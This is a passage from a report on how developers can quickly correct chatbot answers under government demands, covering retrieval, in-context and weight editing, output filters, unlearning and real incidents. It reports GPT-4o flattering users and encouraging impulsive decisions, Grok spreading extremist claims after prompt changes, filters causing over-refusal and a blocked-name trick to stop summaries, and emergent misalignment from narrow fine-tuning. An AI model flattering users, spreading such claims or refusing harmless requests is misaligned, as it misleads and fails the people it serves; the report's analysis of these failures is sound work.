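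Combining patches proved difficult. When Arif and colleagues averaged a prefix against toxic language with one against gender bias, the model's toxic rate returned to 100%, the same as with no patch. The best compromise was to train one prefix on both problems in turn while mixing in old examples, which gave a toxic rate of 58%, compared with 43% for the toxicity prefix alone. A company that receives several demands in a week can't assume that separately trained patches will work together.

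The method also changes general behaviour, and the experiments did not test individual facts. In example A, a written sentence would be quicker. In example B, a developer could train a prefix that makes the model attribute every casualty figure to a source, which would help in other conflicts too, but the developer would have to train it before the six-hour demand arrived. An operator that can send only text to another company's model could not use the method.

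### When chatbots search the web

A retrieval override has no effect unless the chatbot looks something up, and many products let the model decide when to do so. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. In conversations that 613 users donated to the study, about 3–6% of turns involved a search, depending on the platform.

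Instructions can partly shift this behaviour. OpenAI's o4-mini ran a search for 634 of the 1,000 prompts under its own instructions and for 478 under those written for GPT-5.3-chat, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

The wording of a question can also affect how well models use search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on 400 multiple-choice questions, half about recent news and half about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched for just 20% of the news questions, but answered 38 of 39 correctly when it did. Many of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". On questions without one, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast's scores for searching and then answering correctly fell from 0.83–0.85 to 0.57–0.58,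 on a scale from −1 to 1.

In example A, "When do the polls close tonight?" contains such a cue, but "What are the polling hours here?" does not. A model might treat the second question as common knowledge and answer from its weights, so the authority's corrected web page would not affect the answer. The operator can avoid this by having its own software fetch the page whenever someone asks about voting.

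Accuracy also seems to improve when a separate system does the searching instead of the model. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training. The models answered 61–71% correctly with their built-in search tools, and 85–91% with a separate pipeline based on Google Search. Most failures with the built-in tools came from poor search queries or the wrong choice of source. The models had less trouble using the right information once they had it.

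### When a document contradicts the model

An operator may add the authority's page to the prompt while the model's weights still favour 9 p.m. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this kind of conflict on five models with 450 factual questions, many of them about films and books. Each question followed a sentence that stated a wrong answer as fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was more resistant when the fact was well known, but still repeated the wrong answer in 72% of those cases.

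The models followed corrections less often once they had answered from memory. When the contradicting sentence came in a second turn, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed it about 85% of the time, or about 71% for the best-known facts. DeepSeek V3 did so only 53% of the time. *Hy-MultiTurn* describes a similar problem in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated price after several revisions because its own earlier replies still contained the old value. A correction may therefore work least well for voters who return to a conversation that already gave them the wrong closing time.

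A short instruction had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. All five models followed the document essentially every time when told to answer only from it. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the document only 6–12% of the time, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. An operator in example A should therefore combine the authority's page with an instruction to rely on it for polling hours.

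These percentages may be too high for breaking news, where facts such as a closing time or a casualty count can change. The experiment used stable facts, such as who directed a film. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a paper based on a keynote lecture, discusses evidence that models are harder to persuade about facts that change or are disputed.

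The sentences in the experiment were also false, so the results show that a model will repeat an error as readily as a correction. In example B, if an operator forced only the government's statement into the model's context, the chatbot would probably report 12 deaths as fact. Adding the journalists' reports would give the model material for a balanced answer, but it might still favour one side. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier studies in which models shown conflicting passages favoured the one that matched what they had already learned. The operator would need to tell the model to present both figures and check that it does.

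### In-context editing and the CRAFT benchmark

An operator also has to decide which questions should trigger the extra document, because even an irrelevant passage can make a model's answers worse. Jeripity Venkata describes earlier research on six models in which, in over 60% of cases, an unrelated text stopped them from using answers they could give without it.

In-context knowledge editing (IKE) is meant to limit this by putting examples in the prompt. Some state the new fact, some reword the question, and others show neighbouring facts that should not change. In example A, the prompt might contain the new closing time, the same time in answer to "How late can I vote?", and the unchanged nine o'clock closing in the next city. The method also works with models that a company can access only through an API.

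Adding more examples that state the new fact makes the fix more reliable, but it can also lead the model to change neighbouring facts. Wang and colleagues trained a program to choose and order examples that would do well on all three tests. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, it scored 91.1% for reliability, 77.7% for generality and 63.4% for specificity. An earlier program that was rewarded only for reliability scored 87.1%, 79.1% and 41.0%. Specificity improved substantially, but more than a third of the neighbouring facts still failed the test. The scoring was also lenient, since a new answer counted as a success if the model assigned it a higher probability than the old one.

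Tang and colleagues' CRAFT benchmark tests methods on official Chinese statistics and company accounts. The data are so recent that the models they tested knew almost none of the answers in advance. Some questions require the model to combine two new facts, such as a company's total assets of 2 million and liabilities of 1 million, to calculate a debt ratio of 0.5.

Their own method, KEDAS, decides whether a correction is relevant before using it:

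1. The operator stores each correction in several wordings.
2. When a user asks a question, a search program retrieves up to eight stored entries that might apply.
3. A small classifier discards the irrelevant ones.
4. If any remain, the model receives up to three of them and answers with the help of a trained adapter. If none remain, the original model answers as if nothing had changed.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. All figures are percentages.

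| Method and data | New answer given | Two new facts combined | Neighbouring answers unchanged | General answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE, statistics | 99.8 | 43.0 | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| KEDAS, statistics | 99.8 | 81.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| IKE, company accounts | 100.0 | 40.7 | 27.5 | 11.6 |
| KEDAS, company accounts | 99.9 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 100.0 |

Both methods look almost perfect in the first column, but IKE changed nearly nine in ten of the model's answers to general questions unrelated to the new facts. It did less damage on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, where about 82% of these answers stayed the same. The relevance classifier accounts for much of KEDAS's advantage. Without it, the share of unchanged general answers on the statistics data fell from 100% to 11.4%.

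KEDAS needed about two hours of training on one graphics processor, but a company could do this long before any demand arrived. Adding the corrections for both test sets then took about 50 minutes, so adding a single new closing time should take far less. The classifier would have to recognise which city and election a voter means in example A, and questions about one air strike among many in example B. The method would then supply whatever the operator had stored, either the government's number or both numbers with their sources.

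### Word lists and classifiers

The simplest output filter is a word list, such as the rule against answers that contain both "polls" and "9 p.m." An operator can write one in minutes and explain exactly what it does, but it doesn't take meaning into account. A rule against "140" near the name of the town in example B would block the disputed claim, but it would also block the sentence "The government denies that 140 civilians died" and miss the phrase "more than ten dozen deaths".

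A classifier judges the whole answer and can catch rewordings, but it makes less predictable mistakes. *CompliBench* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether a chatbot's replies followed a company's guidelines. GPT-5 was very accurate on replies that complied but missed more of the violations, as did most of the models. A much smaller model trained for the task detected more violations than GPT-5 in every domain. This suggests a narrow classifier can work well, but the developer needs examples and time to train it.

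Canaverde and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they tested four AI judges on answers of known quality. The judges wrongly rejected 9–15% of the answers that followed a rule but accepted fewer than 2% of those that broke it. The violations were deliberate, so they were probably easy to spot. Together, the two studies show that a developer can't rely on published error rates and must measure error rates itself on the claim it wants to block.

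Filters that block too much contribute to over-refusal, a chatbot's tendency to turn down harmless requests. In example A, a cautious classifier might block every answer about polling hours, including the correct ones.

### Why a small error rate can block many good answers

False claims are usually rare among a chatbot's answers, so even an accurate filter can block far more good answers than bad ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot sends 100 million messages a day, and 2,000 of them repeat a particular false claim. A filter that catches 95% of those 2,000 and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would block 1,900 messages that repeat the claim and about 100,000 that don't.

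- False claims blocked: 2,000 × 0.95 = 1,900
- False claims missed: 2,000 − 1,900 = 100
- Good answers blocked: 99,998,000 × 0.001 = 99,998, or about 100,000

The filter blocks about 53 good answers for every one that contains the false claim, even though it classifies about 99.9% of all messages correctly. If the developer reported only the 95% catch rate to the government, it would leave out most of the filter's effects.

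A developer can improve the result by checking fewer messages. Suppose a word list first selects 50,000 messages that mention the city and its polling stations, including all 2,000 with the false claim. If the classifier has the same error rates on these messages, it blocks 1,900 bad answers and only 48 good ones. In practice it would probably make more mistakes, because the messages are all about the same subject. With a false alarm rate of 10%, within the range Canaverde and colleagues measured, it would block 4,800 good answers. That is far fewer than 100,000, but all of them would be about voting in that city.

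The same approach works less well in example B. People can discuss an air strike without naming the town, so the word list would miss more of the relevant messages. The classifier also has no agreed definition of an error to learn. If the developer trains it to block the figure of 140, it will also block accurate reports about the dispute.

### BloomScrub and the limits of exact matching

Some filters can guarantee that they will catch a given text, but only in its exact wording. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents BloomScrub, a method designed to keep models from reproducing long passages of copyrighted text. It uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that shows whether a piece of text belongs to a collection. A Bloom filter never misses a piece that is in the collection, but it occasionally reports one that isn't.

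BloomScrub works as follows:

1. The operator indexes every 25-character sequence in the protected texts.
2. The model writes an answer, and the program looks up each 25-character sequence in the index. It joins consecutive matches into longer quotations.
3. If a quotation exceeds a set length, such as 50 characters, a second model receives the matching passages and rewrites the answer to avoid them.
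4. The program checks the new version and repeats the process up to a fixed number of times.
5. If a long quotation still remains, the user receives a refusal.

The guarantee holds because the index misses nothing and the system refuses to answer as a last resort. The researchers tested the method on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained on news articles so that it would copy them. About 20% of its unfiltered answers contained a quotation longer than 100 characters. Rewriting cut this to 0.1% or less. Between 6% and 11% of the rewritten answers still contained a quotation longer than 50 characters, and refusals removed all of these. Rewriting barely affected the model's ability to answer questions about the facts in the articles.

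A system prompt against copying did much worse in the same experiment. On one set of articles, the longest copied passage was 542 characters with or without the prompt. On the other, it grew from 314 to 575 characters. Another method prevented the model from completing any sequence of words in the protected texts. It shortened the longest passages considerably, but left some sentences with missing word endings and stray spaces.

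BloomScrub can also block too much. The name "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" has 62 characters, so an answer that needs it would exceed a 50-character limit. The rewriting model can leave such names in place, but if the operator enforces the limit without exceptions, BloomScrub refuses to answer.

BloomScrub would suit an order to stop reproducing a particular leaked document or a long defamatory passage. It does not stop the model from expressing the same ideas in other words, and its own rewriting step rephrases them. In example A, "9 p.m." is much too short for the index to detect. In example B, BloomScrub could remove long quotations from the journalists' reports, but the chatbot could still tell users that 140 civilians had died.

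## Experiments on changing the model itself

Prompts, retrieval overrides and filters don't change the weights, so the old answer can return when one of them fails. Some demands also concern more than the output. China's rules require providers to correct the model through training, and a privacy regulator may want personal data deleted. Developers that publish their weights have another reason to change them, because people who download a model can run it without the filters.

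Fine-tuning, weight-based knowledge editing and unlearning can change a model's weights, but they are of little use when an error comes from a web page. In example B, the figure of 140 came from news reports, and the chatbot could find it again after any amount of training. The editing experiments described here also used open models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the exact scores may not apply to the much larger models behind the leading chatbots.

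### Fine-tuning and its side effects

To fine-tune a model for example A, a developer would take these steps:

1. The developer writes questions about the closing time in many wordings, each with the answer 8 p.m. It adds unrelated questions with the answers that the model should keep.
2. A training program measures how much probability the model gives to each word of the wanted answers.
3. The program adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability, and repeats this until the model answers correctly.
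4. The developer tests the new model and puts it into every product that used the old one.

Changing a single fact in a model takes little data or computing, but the side effects depend heavily on how the developer sets up the training. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3-8B to correct one fact at a time. The first produced the new answer 96% of the time but left only 2% of unrelated answers unchanged. The second produced the new answer only 57% of the time but left 96% of unrelated answers unchanged.

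*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba. The fine-tuned model almost always gave the new answer and preserved about 96% of unrelated ones. However, it correctly answered only 69% of questions that depended on the new fact, even under lenient scoring.

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the facts in question. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier findings. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that as few as ten harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that even harmless data could weaken it. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on one narrow task, writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in unrelated areas, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

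Training a model on insecure code is very different from correcting a polling place's closing time, so the result does not mean that such a correction would make a chatbot malicious. But a developer that tested only election questions would miss such a change, so it would have to repeat its general safety tests after even a small round of training.

### Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing is meant to change much less of the model. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the most common approach, locate-then-edit, with the unfinished sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". The original model completes it with "French", and the edit is supposed to change this to "English". Researchers often use false answers like this one because the model is unlikely to give them without the edit.

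A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. The edit works as follows:

1. The editing program looks for the token and the layer where a change has the most effect on the answer. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name, in this case "Darrieux".
2. It records k, the list of numbers that represents this token just before the chosen weights, W. The unedited model multiplies the two to get Wk.
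3. It searches for a different result, m, that would make the model answer "English".
4. It calculates a change to the weights, Δ, that brings (W + Δ)k as close as possible to m.

The program must also protect other facts. It therefore takes a sample of them, often from Wikipedia, and chooses the Δ that minimises

Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ for the facts to change + λ Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ for the facts to keep.

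For the facts to keep, m is the result the model already produced. The number λ is the weight given to preserving those facts. If it is too low, the edit damages other answers, and if it is too high, the edit may not work.

The method needs only the sample and one sentence about the new fact. However, it changes how the model responds to a name, and the formula doesn't require the model to understand the sentence around that name.

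### The drop from 96% to 38.5%

Earlier studies reported that edits worked about 96% of the time. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested such edits on ordinary factual questions that the models had answered wrongly. Six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors in Llama-2-7b-chat. The best, a form of fine-tuning, corrected 61.1%, and the worst 1.2%.

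Most of the drop came from how researchers had scored the edits. In the older tests, they asked the question in exactly the words used for the edit. They also used teacher forcing, which replaces any wrong word in the model's answer with the correct one before the model predicts the next. They then cut the answer off at the length of the correct one and gave partial credit for matching tokens.

Yang and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time. The table shows the effect on ROME, a well-known locate-then-edit method, tested on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

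| Test conditions | Edits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Older test | 98.5% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0% |
| No correct words supplied during the answer | 85.1% |
| A language model judges the answer, with no partial credit | 78.3% |
| The model decides where to stop | 55.6% |

The last change had the largest effect because edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. One model was asked when April Fools' Day ends and wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". In example A, an edited chatbot might say that polls close at 8 p.m. and then add that voters have until nine, and the older test would count this as a success.

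Single edits did little damage to unrelated answers, but long series of edits did a lot. After 1,000 consecutive edits, only about 9% of the corrections still worked on average, and 21% of unrelated answers were intact. The form of fine-tuning that did best on single edits still gave the new answer 40.5% of the time, but it preserved at most a fifth of unrelated answers. Newer edits also disrupted earlier ones, so a company that edited its model for every government order could break its compliance with earlier orders while carrying out later ones.

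### Edited models and the word "not"

Liu and colleagues found a different weakness by adding the word "not" to the test. After editing the model to change Danielle Darrieux's mother language to English, they prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact could continue with any language except English.

Researchers tested nine locate-then-edit methods on Llama-3-8B, with 2,000 edits for each dataset. On one widely used dataset, the methods scored 96–98% on the normal test. But when the sentence contained "not", the models still gave the edited answer 67–77% of the time. The models seemed to have learned, for example, to say "English" after "Darrieux" almost regardless of the words in between.

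The paper says that all nine methods collapsed on all four datasets, but its figures are more mixed. On one dataset, only 4–8% of the negated sentences produced the edited answer, although fewer of the edits had worked on that dataset to begin with. Completing an unfinished negative sentence is also an unusual task for a chatbot.

A true-or-false test is closer to what users do. After Qwen2.5-7B was edited with a method called MEMIT, it produced the new answer 93.4% of the time on the first dataset. But when the researchers asked the edited model whether the same statement was true, it answered yes only 37.3% of the time. In example A, an edited chatbot could answer that polls close at 8 p.m. when one voter asks for the closing time, and answer "false" when another asks whether polls close at 8 p.m.

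The researchers also edited the models with negative statements. After an edit saying that Darrieux's language is *not* English, Llama-3-8B still answered "English" to the ordinary question in 76–86% of cases on the first dataset. If the developer in example B tried to suppress the number of deaths by editing its model with the statement "The number of civilians killed was not 140", it could strengthen the link between the air strike and that number. The edit would need to supply a different number, and the developer doesn't know the true one.

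### IBKE and REPAIR

Newer methods address some of these weaknesses. Chen and colleagues developed IBKE, which trains a separate program to edit the model. The program takes the weight changes that ordinary fine-tuning would make, compresses them to keep only the information that should carry over to related questions, and then adjusts the model's weights.

For example, one edit may state that Kostaive is a vaccine against COVID-19, and another that COVID-19 can cause respiratory failure. The model should then be able to answer that Kostaive protects against a disease that can cause respiratory failure. On a large set of such questions, IBKE scored about 96% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 64% for AlphaEdit, a recent locate-then-edit method. IBKE also preserved about 97% of unrelated answers.

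IBKE did less well on unfamiliar kinds of edits. On a dataset of deliberately false facts, it scored 55% on related questions. This rose to 84% after the researchers added 512 training examples from each of three more datasets, including that one. The scoring was also generous, because an answer to a related question counted if each correct token was among the model's five most likely choices, even if the model would not have written it. This is close to the test that Yang and colleagues had criticised, so the 96% score probably overstates how well IBKE would do in real conversations.

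REPAIR is designed for long series of edits. It stores them in copies of some of the model's weights and uses a copy only when a question seems relevant to an edit. The system regularly checks which edits have failed, deletes the worst copy and trains a new one on the failures. It later merges the copies.

After a single edit to Llama-3-8B, REPAIR and WISE, an earlier method that also stores edits separately, both scored 0.95 out of 1 on a combined measure of the three tests of a fix. After 1,000 edits, REPAIR's score had fallen to 0.73 and WISE's to 0.47. The model edited with REPAIR then gave the corrected answer only 68% of the time. After 100 edits, the model's score on a general exam covering 57 subjects had fallen from 65.9% to 63.3%.

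IBKE and REPAIR respond to two real problems: poor performance on related questions and damage from repeated edits. The three tests their developers used do not cover negation, so good scores don't rule out the shortcut that Liu and colleagues found. An AI developer would have to test for that shortcut separately.

### Editing time and release time

The edit itself can take seconds or minutes. In one run, REPAIR made 100 edits in about 412 seconds, or roughly four seconds each. The *REPAIR* paper also reports a much slower rate of 0.8–0.9 edits per minute for large-scale use. Either speed would be fast enough to make one correction within India's three-hour deadline or the EU's one-hour deadline.

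Some methods need much longer preparation. Training IBKE's editing program took three to seven days on one or two graphics processors. A developer could do this before any order arrived, but would have to repeat it for each new model because the program learns to edit a particular set of weights.

These times do not include the time needed to release the changed model safely. Wang and colleagues say deployment also requires authenticated edits, logs, human review, and tests of both the intended change and its side effects. In example A, the developer would run the three tests of a fix, add true-or-false questions, and repeat its general safety tests. It would then replace the model in each product, perhaps starting with a small share of users.

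The editing experiments did not measure how long this work takes, and the three months in China's 2023 draft rules was only a regulator's proposal. A developer with automated tests could probably release a small change within days or weeks. To meet a deadline of hours, it would still need a prompt or filter until the new model was ready.

### Retraining and unlearning

A developer ordered to delete something from a model might turn to unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals the term covers: removal, which means eliminating the effect of particular training data on the weights, and suppression, which means making the model less likely to produce certain outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee achieving the other.

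The surest way to remove data is to train a new model without it:

1. The developer finds every copy of the material in the training data.
2. It deletes those copies.
3. It trains a new model from the beginning on what is left.
4. It repeats the later training that taught the old model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.
5. It tests the new model and replaces the old one.

Researchers often call retraining from scratch without the unwanted data the gold standard, but it is extremely expensive for a large model, and the developer loses the benefit of all its earlier training. Finding every copy of the data is also difficult, because the developer must decide what counts as a copy. For example, a person's request to delete pictures of them might or might not cover family photos and pictures where they are in the background.

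Developers can remove data with less computation than retraining takes, but some methods work only if the developer trained the original model in a special way, which it can't do once the model is finished. Other methods change the existing weights to approximate what retraining would have produced. Researchers developed nearly all of these for systems that sort data into categories, and they do not transfer easily to language models.

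Most unlearning for language models is therefore a form of suppression. The developer collects examples of the unwanted material, trains or edits the model to make it less likely to produce such material, and then checks whether it still does. This takes far fewer resources than retraining, but the weights are still shaped by the old training data. Bogen and colleagues point out that these methods resemble ordinary safety training more than forgetting.

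Even complete removal may not stop an output. A model can produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Similarly, the image generator CommonCanvas can generate images that resemble Mickey Mouse, although its developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures. Those pictures included personal photographs that showed the character.

A user may also paste the removed information into a question, or a search tool may fetch it, and the model can then use it as if the unlearning had never happened.

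### Text that survives in the weights

Research on copyrighted books provides strong evidence that a model can stop producing material without losing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* examined models that normally refuse to reproduce long passages from books. After further training for a different purpose, the models produced long passages, some more than 460 words, from books that were not part of that training.

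The researchers compared versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-405B from different stages of training, measuring how much of a book each could reproduce in matching passages of at least five words. The original version reproduced 92% of one book. Meta's instruction training reduced the share to between 10% and 25% for the books tested, but the researchers' further training raised it again to between 50% and 80%. They conclude that safety training "hides memorization rather than removing it".

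These percentages combine many attempts, and in the wider experiments most of the matching text came in runs of fewer than ten words. Popular books also survived better than obscure ones, probably because more copies and quotations appear in training data. A single disputed figure from a few news reports might leave a much weaker trace. But facts can return too, and Liu and colleagues cite research by Xie and colleagues (2025) in which carefully written prompts made edited models give their original answers again.

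The book experiments also tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which had memorised largely the same passages. An order against one company would not remove the text from its competitors' models. An output filter lowered some of Google's scores by blocking the passages, which shows that a safeguard outside the weights can be useful.

### Orders that demand deletion

An order to "delete" something from a chatbot could mean deleting it from the training files, the weights or the answers. The developer can delete a file quickly, and it can suppress answers with a filter or further training. To be sure of removing a file's influence on the weights, it would have to retrain the model without the file or withdraw the model. Regulators sometimes seek to have an entire model destroyed, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement.

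The law does not always require developers to remove information from a model's weights. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, but lawyers disagree about how it applies to trained models. In a 2019 case, the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search links from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. A court could take the same approach to a chatbot and let the developer suppress the information in its outputs.

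Suppression does not solve the problem of a company using someone's data without permission, because the company still benefits from the data. Removing data from the training files may do nothing for users if the problem is that they see a false or private statement. Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators decide whether they want suppression or removal and then ask for reasonable best efforts, since no method can guarantee a perfect result. That standard makes sense for a model that composes new answers each time, but it gives companies room to do too little, so an order would need to specify which tests count as reasonable.

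The two goals can even conflict. A filter that blocks a person's address or a passage from a book needs some record of what to block, so a company that deleted every trace could no longer run the filter. An order to delete everything would also make mistakes harder to undo. If a court later ruled that the government in example B was wrong to demand the removal of the higher casualty figure, the developer could switch off a filter, or return to the old weights if it had been allowed to keep them.

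## How quickly companies have changed live chatbots by choice

Retraining is far too slow for a six-hour deadline, and most experiments on faster methods were not run on commercial chatbots. Urgent changes that companies made without a government order better show how long a fix takes in a working product. These cases involve flattery, hate speech, blocked names and medical advice rather than disputed facts, but some of the companies published accounts of when they noticed a fault and what they did about it.

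### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gives this timeline:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update and finished the next day.
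- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it was clear to staff that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began replacing the update with the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

On Tuesday, OpenAI had finished the rollback for free users but was still restoring the old version for paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI took a full day to roll back the update to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

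OpenAI therefore made the first change on the day it recognised the problem and completed the full repair about two days later. It did not report how much the prompt change achieved on its own. The rollback was quick partly because the older model already existed. In example A, restoring an older model would not help if that model also gave 9 p.m. as the closing time. A rollback also removes everything else in an update, which for OpenAI included changes meant to improve ChatGPT's memory and give it fresher data.

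OpenAI's tests before the release had missed the flattery. During training, the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had good results, but none of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company rushing out a fix for a government would have even less time to find a side effect that its standard tests do not cover.

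How long a fault lasts can depend more on how soon the company notices it than on how long the repair takes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two cases. In June 2025, automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content after an update to its o4-mini model, and OpenAI began rolling the update back less than a week after releasing it. On 10 January 2026, the company shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question in two of its settings, and accidentally shortened it in a third. It restored the third setting on 4 February, 25 days later. Thinking time is hard for users to measure, which may be why this fault lasted longer.

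### Grok's system prompt in May and July 2025

xAI has repeatedly changed Grok's behaviour through its system prompt, sometimes by accident. In February 2025, users of X noticed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had added it and that the company "immediately reverted it" once users pointed it out, Fortune (2025) reported. Users could find the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt.

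The next fault began on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, according to a company statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Someone had changed the prompt of Grok's account on X without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects, including baseball, animals and taxes (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The false statements continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

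In this incident, a prompt failed the test of specificity because an instruction about one subject changed answers about others. An operator in example B could cause the same problem by adding a forceful instruction about the air strike. It can also be hard to tell which answers a change has affected. Around the same time, Grok questioned the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

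After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and announced measures to stop employees from changing them without review. Review takes time, but an employee who can change the prompt alone could make a mistake that no one catches or be pressured into a change.

These measures did not prevent a more serious failure two months later. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update added old instructions the company no longer meant to use. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the chatbot's replies on X after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

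xAI's staff had noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, and the 16 hours ended at about 3 p.m. They therefore took at least three hours to pause the replies, which is the whole of India's deadline, even though Grok was posting in public on an affiliated network. Pausing Grok stopped the harmful replies but also all the others.

To find the cause, xAI's staff experimented with the instructions, including removing some to see what changed. In an explanation published on 12 July and quoted by Willison (2025), xAI blamed three of the old instructions, including one to understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them in the reply. xAI said these instructions led Grok to prioritize matching earlier posts in a thread over answering responsibly, so it reinforced hate speech that users had already written. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system.

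The explanation is unusually detailed but may be incomplete. The weekend's instruction about politically incorrect claims also came shortly before the failure, and xAI removed it from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use. According to The Decoder, a similar permission was still in the prompt of the newer Grok 4. Because xAI made several changes after the incident, outsiders cannot tell how much each one helped fix the problem.

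A week after the failure, xAI had to patch Grok again. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral joke about "MechaHitler", according to the company's statement in Willison. xAI changed the prompt to make Grok rely on its own analysis instead of past statements by Grok. The same thing could happen in example B if journalists wrote about the government's demand, because a chatbot that searched the web would find the figure of 140 in their articles.

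Published prompts also let outsiders check what a change does. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, using system prompts that xAI had published at different times. Under a prompt from May 2025, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". Under the July prompt, it gave a definite answer. According to The Decoder, the newspaper concluded that xAI had systematically pushed Grok's answers to the right. A company that changed a chatbot under government pressure could allow the same kind of comparison by publishing its old and new prompts.

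### Names that ChatGPT refused to write

In late 2024, ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". If a user typed the name anywhere in a conversation, the chatbot showed an error message and ended the chat, 404 Media reported. The error occurred even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards, which suggests that a filter checked its answers as well as users' questions.

Reddit users raised the problem on 26 November, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. On 3 December, OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT could write the name again less than a day later, according to ZME Science. The fix therefore came about a week after the first public report. The date when OpenAI's staff first noticed the problem is not public.

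Many online theories concerned the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, who said he had never asked OpenAI to remove his name. The filter could not tell people with the same name apart, so a student who asked about the historian David Mayer would have received the same error. The report in the AI Incident Database warns that such filters also make users vulnerable to attack. For example, someone could put a blocked name in a document to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

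OpenAI unblocked one name but kept the filter. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* listed other names that still caused errors, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. According to Mind Matters, OpenAI said ChatGPT may withhold information about some people to protect their privacy, so some blocks may have begun with requests or complaints. If so, OpenAI chose a measure that was quick to apply but also blocked harmless uses of the names.

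### AI Overviews for individual searches

Google can remove AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, for individual queries. It removed many after the feature's US launch in 2024, when some advised people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks, according to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*.

A more serious case followed in January 2026. The Guardian had found that Google's summaries about liver tests gave "normal" ranges without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A seriously ill person could have wrongly concluded from them that a result was healthy. On 11 January, the newspaper reported that Google had removed the summaries for two questions, about the normal ranges for liver blood tests and for liver function tests.

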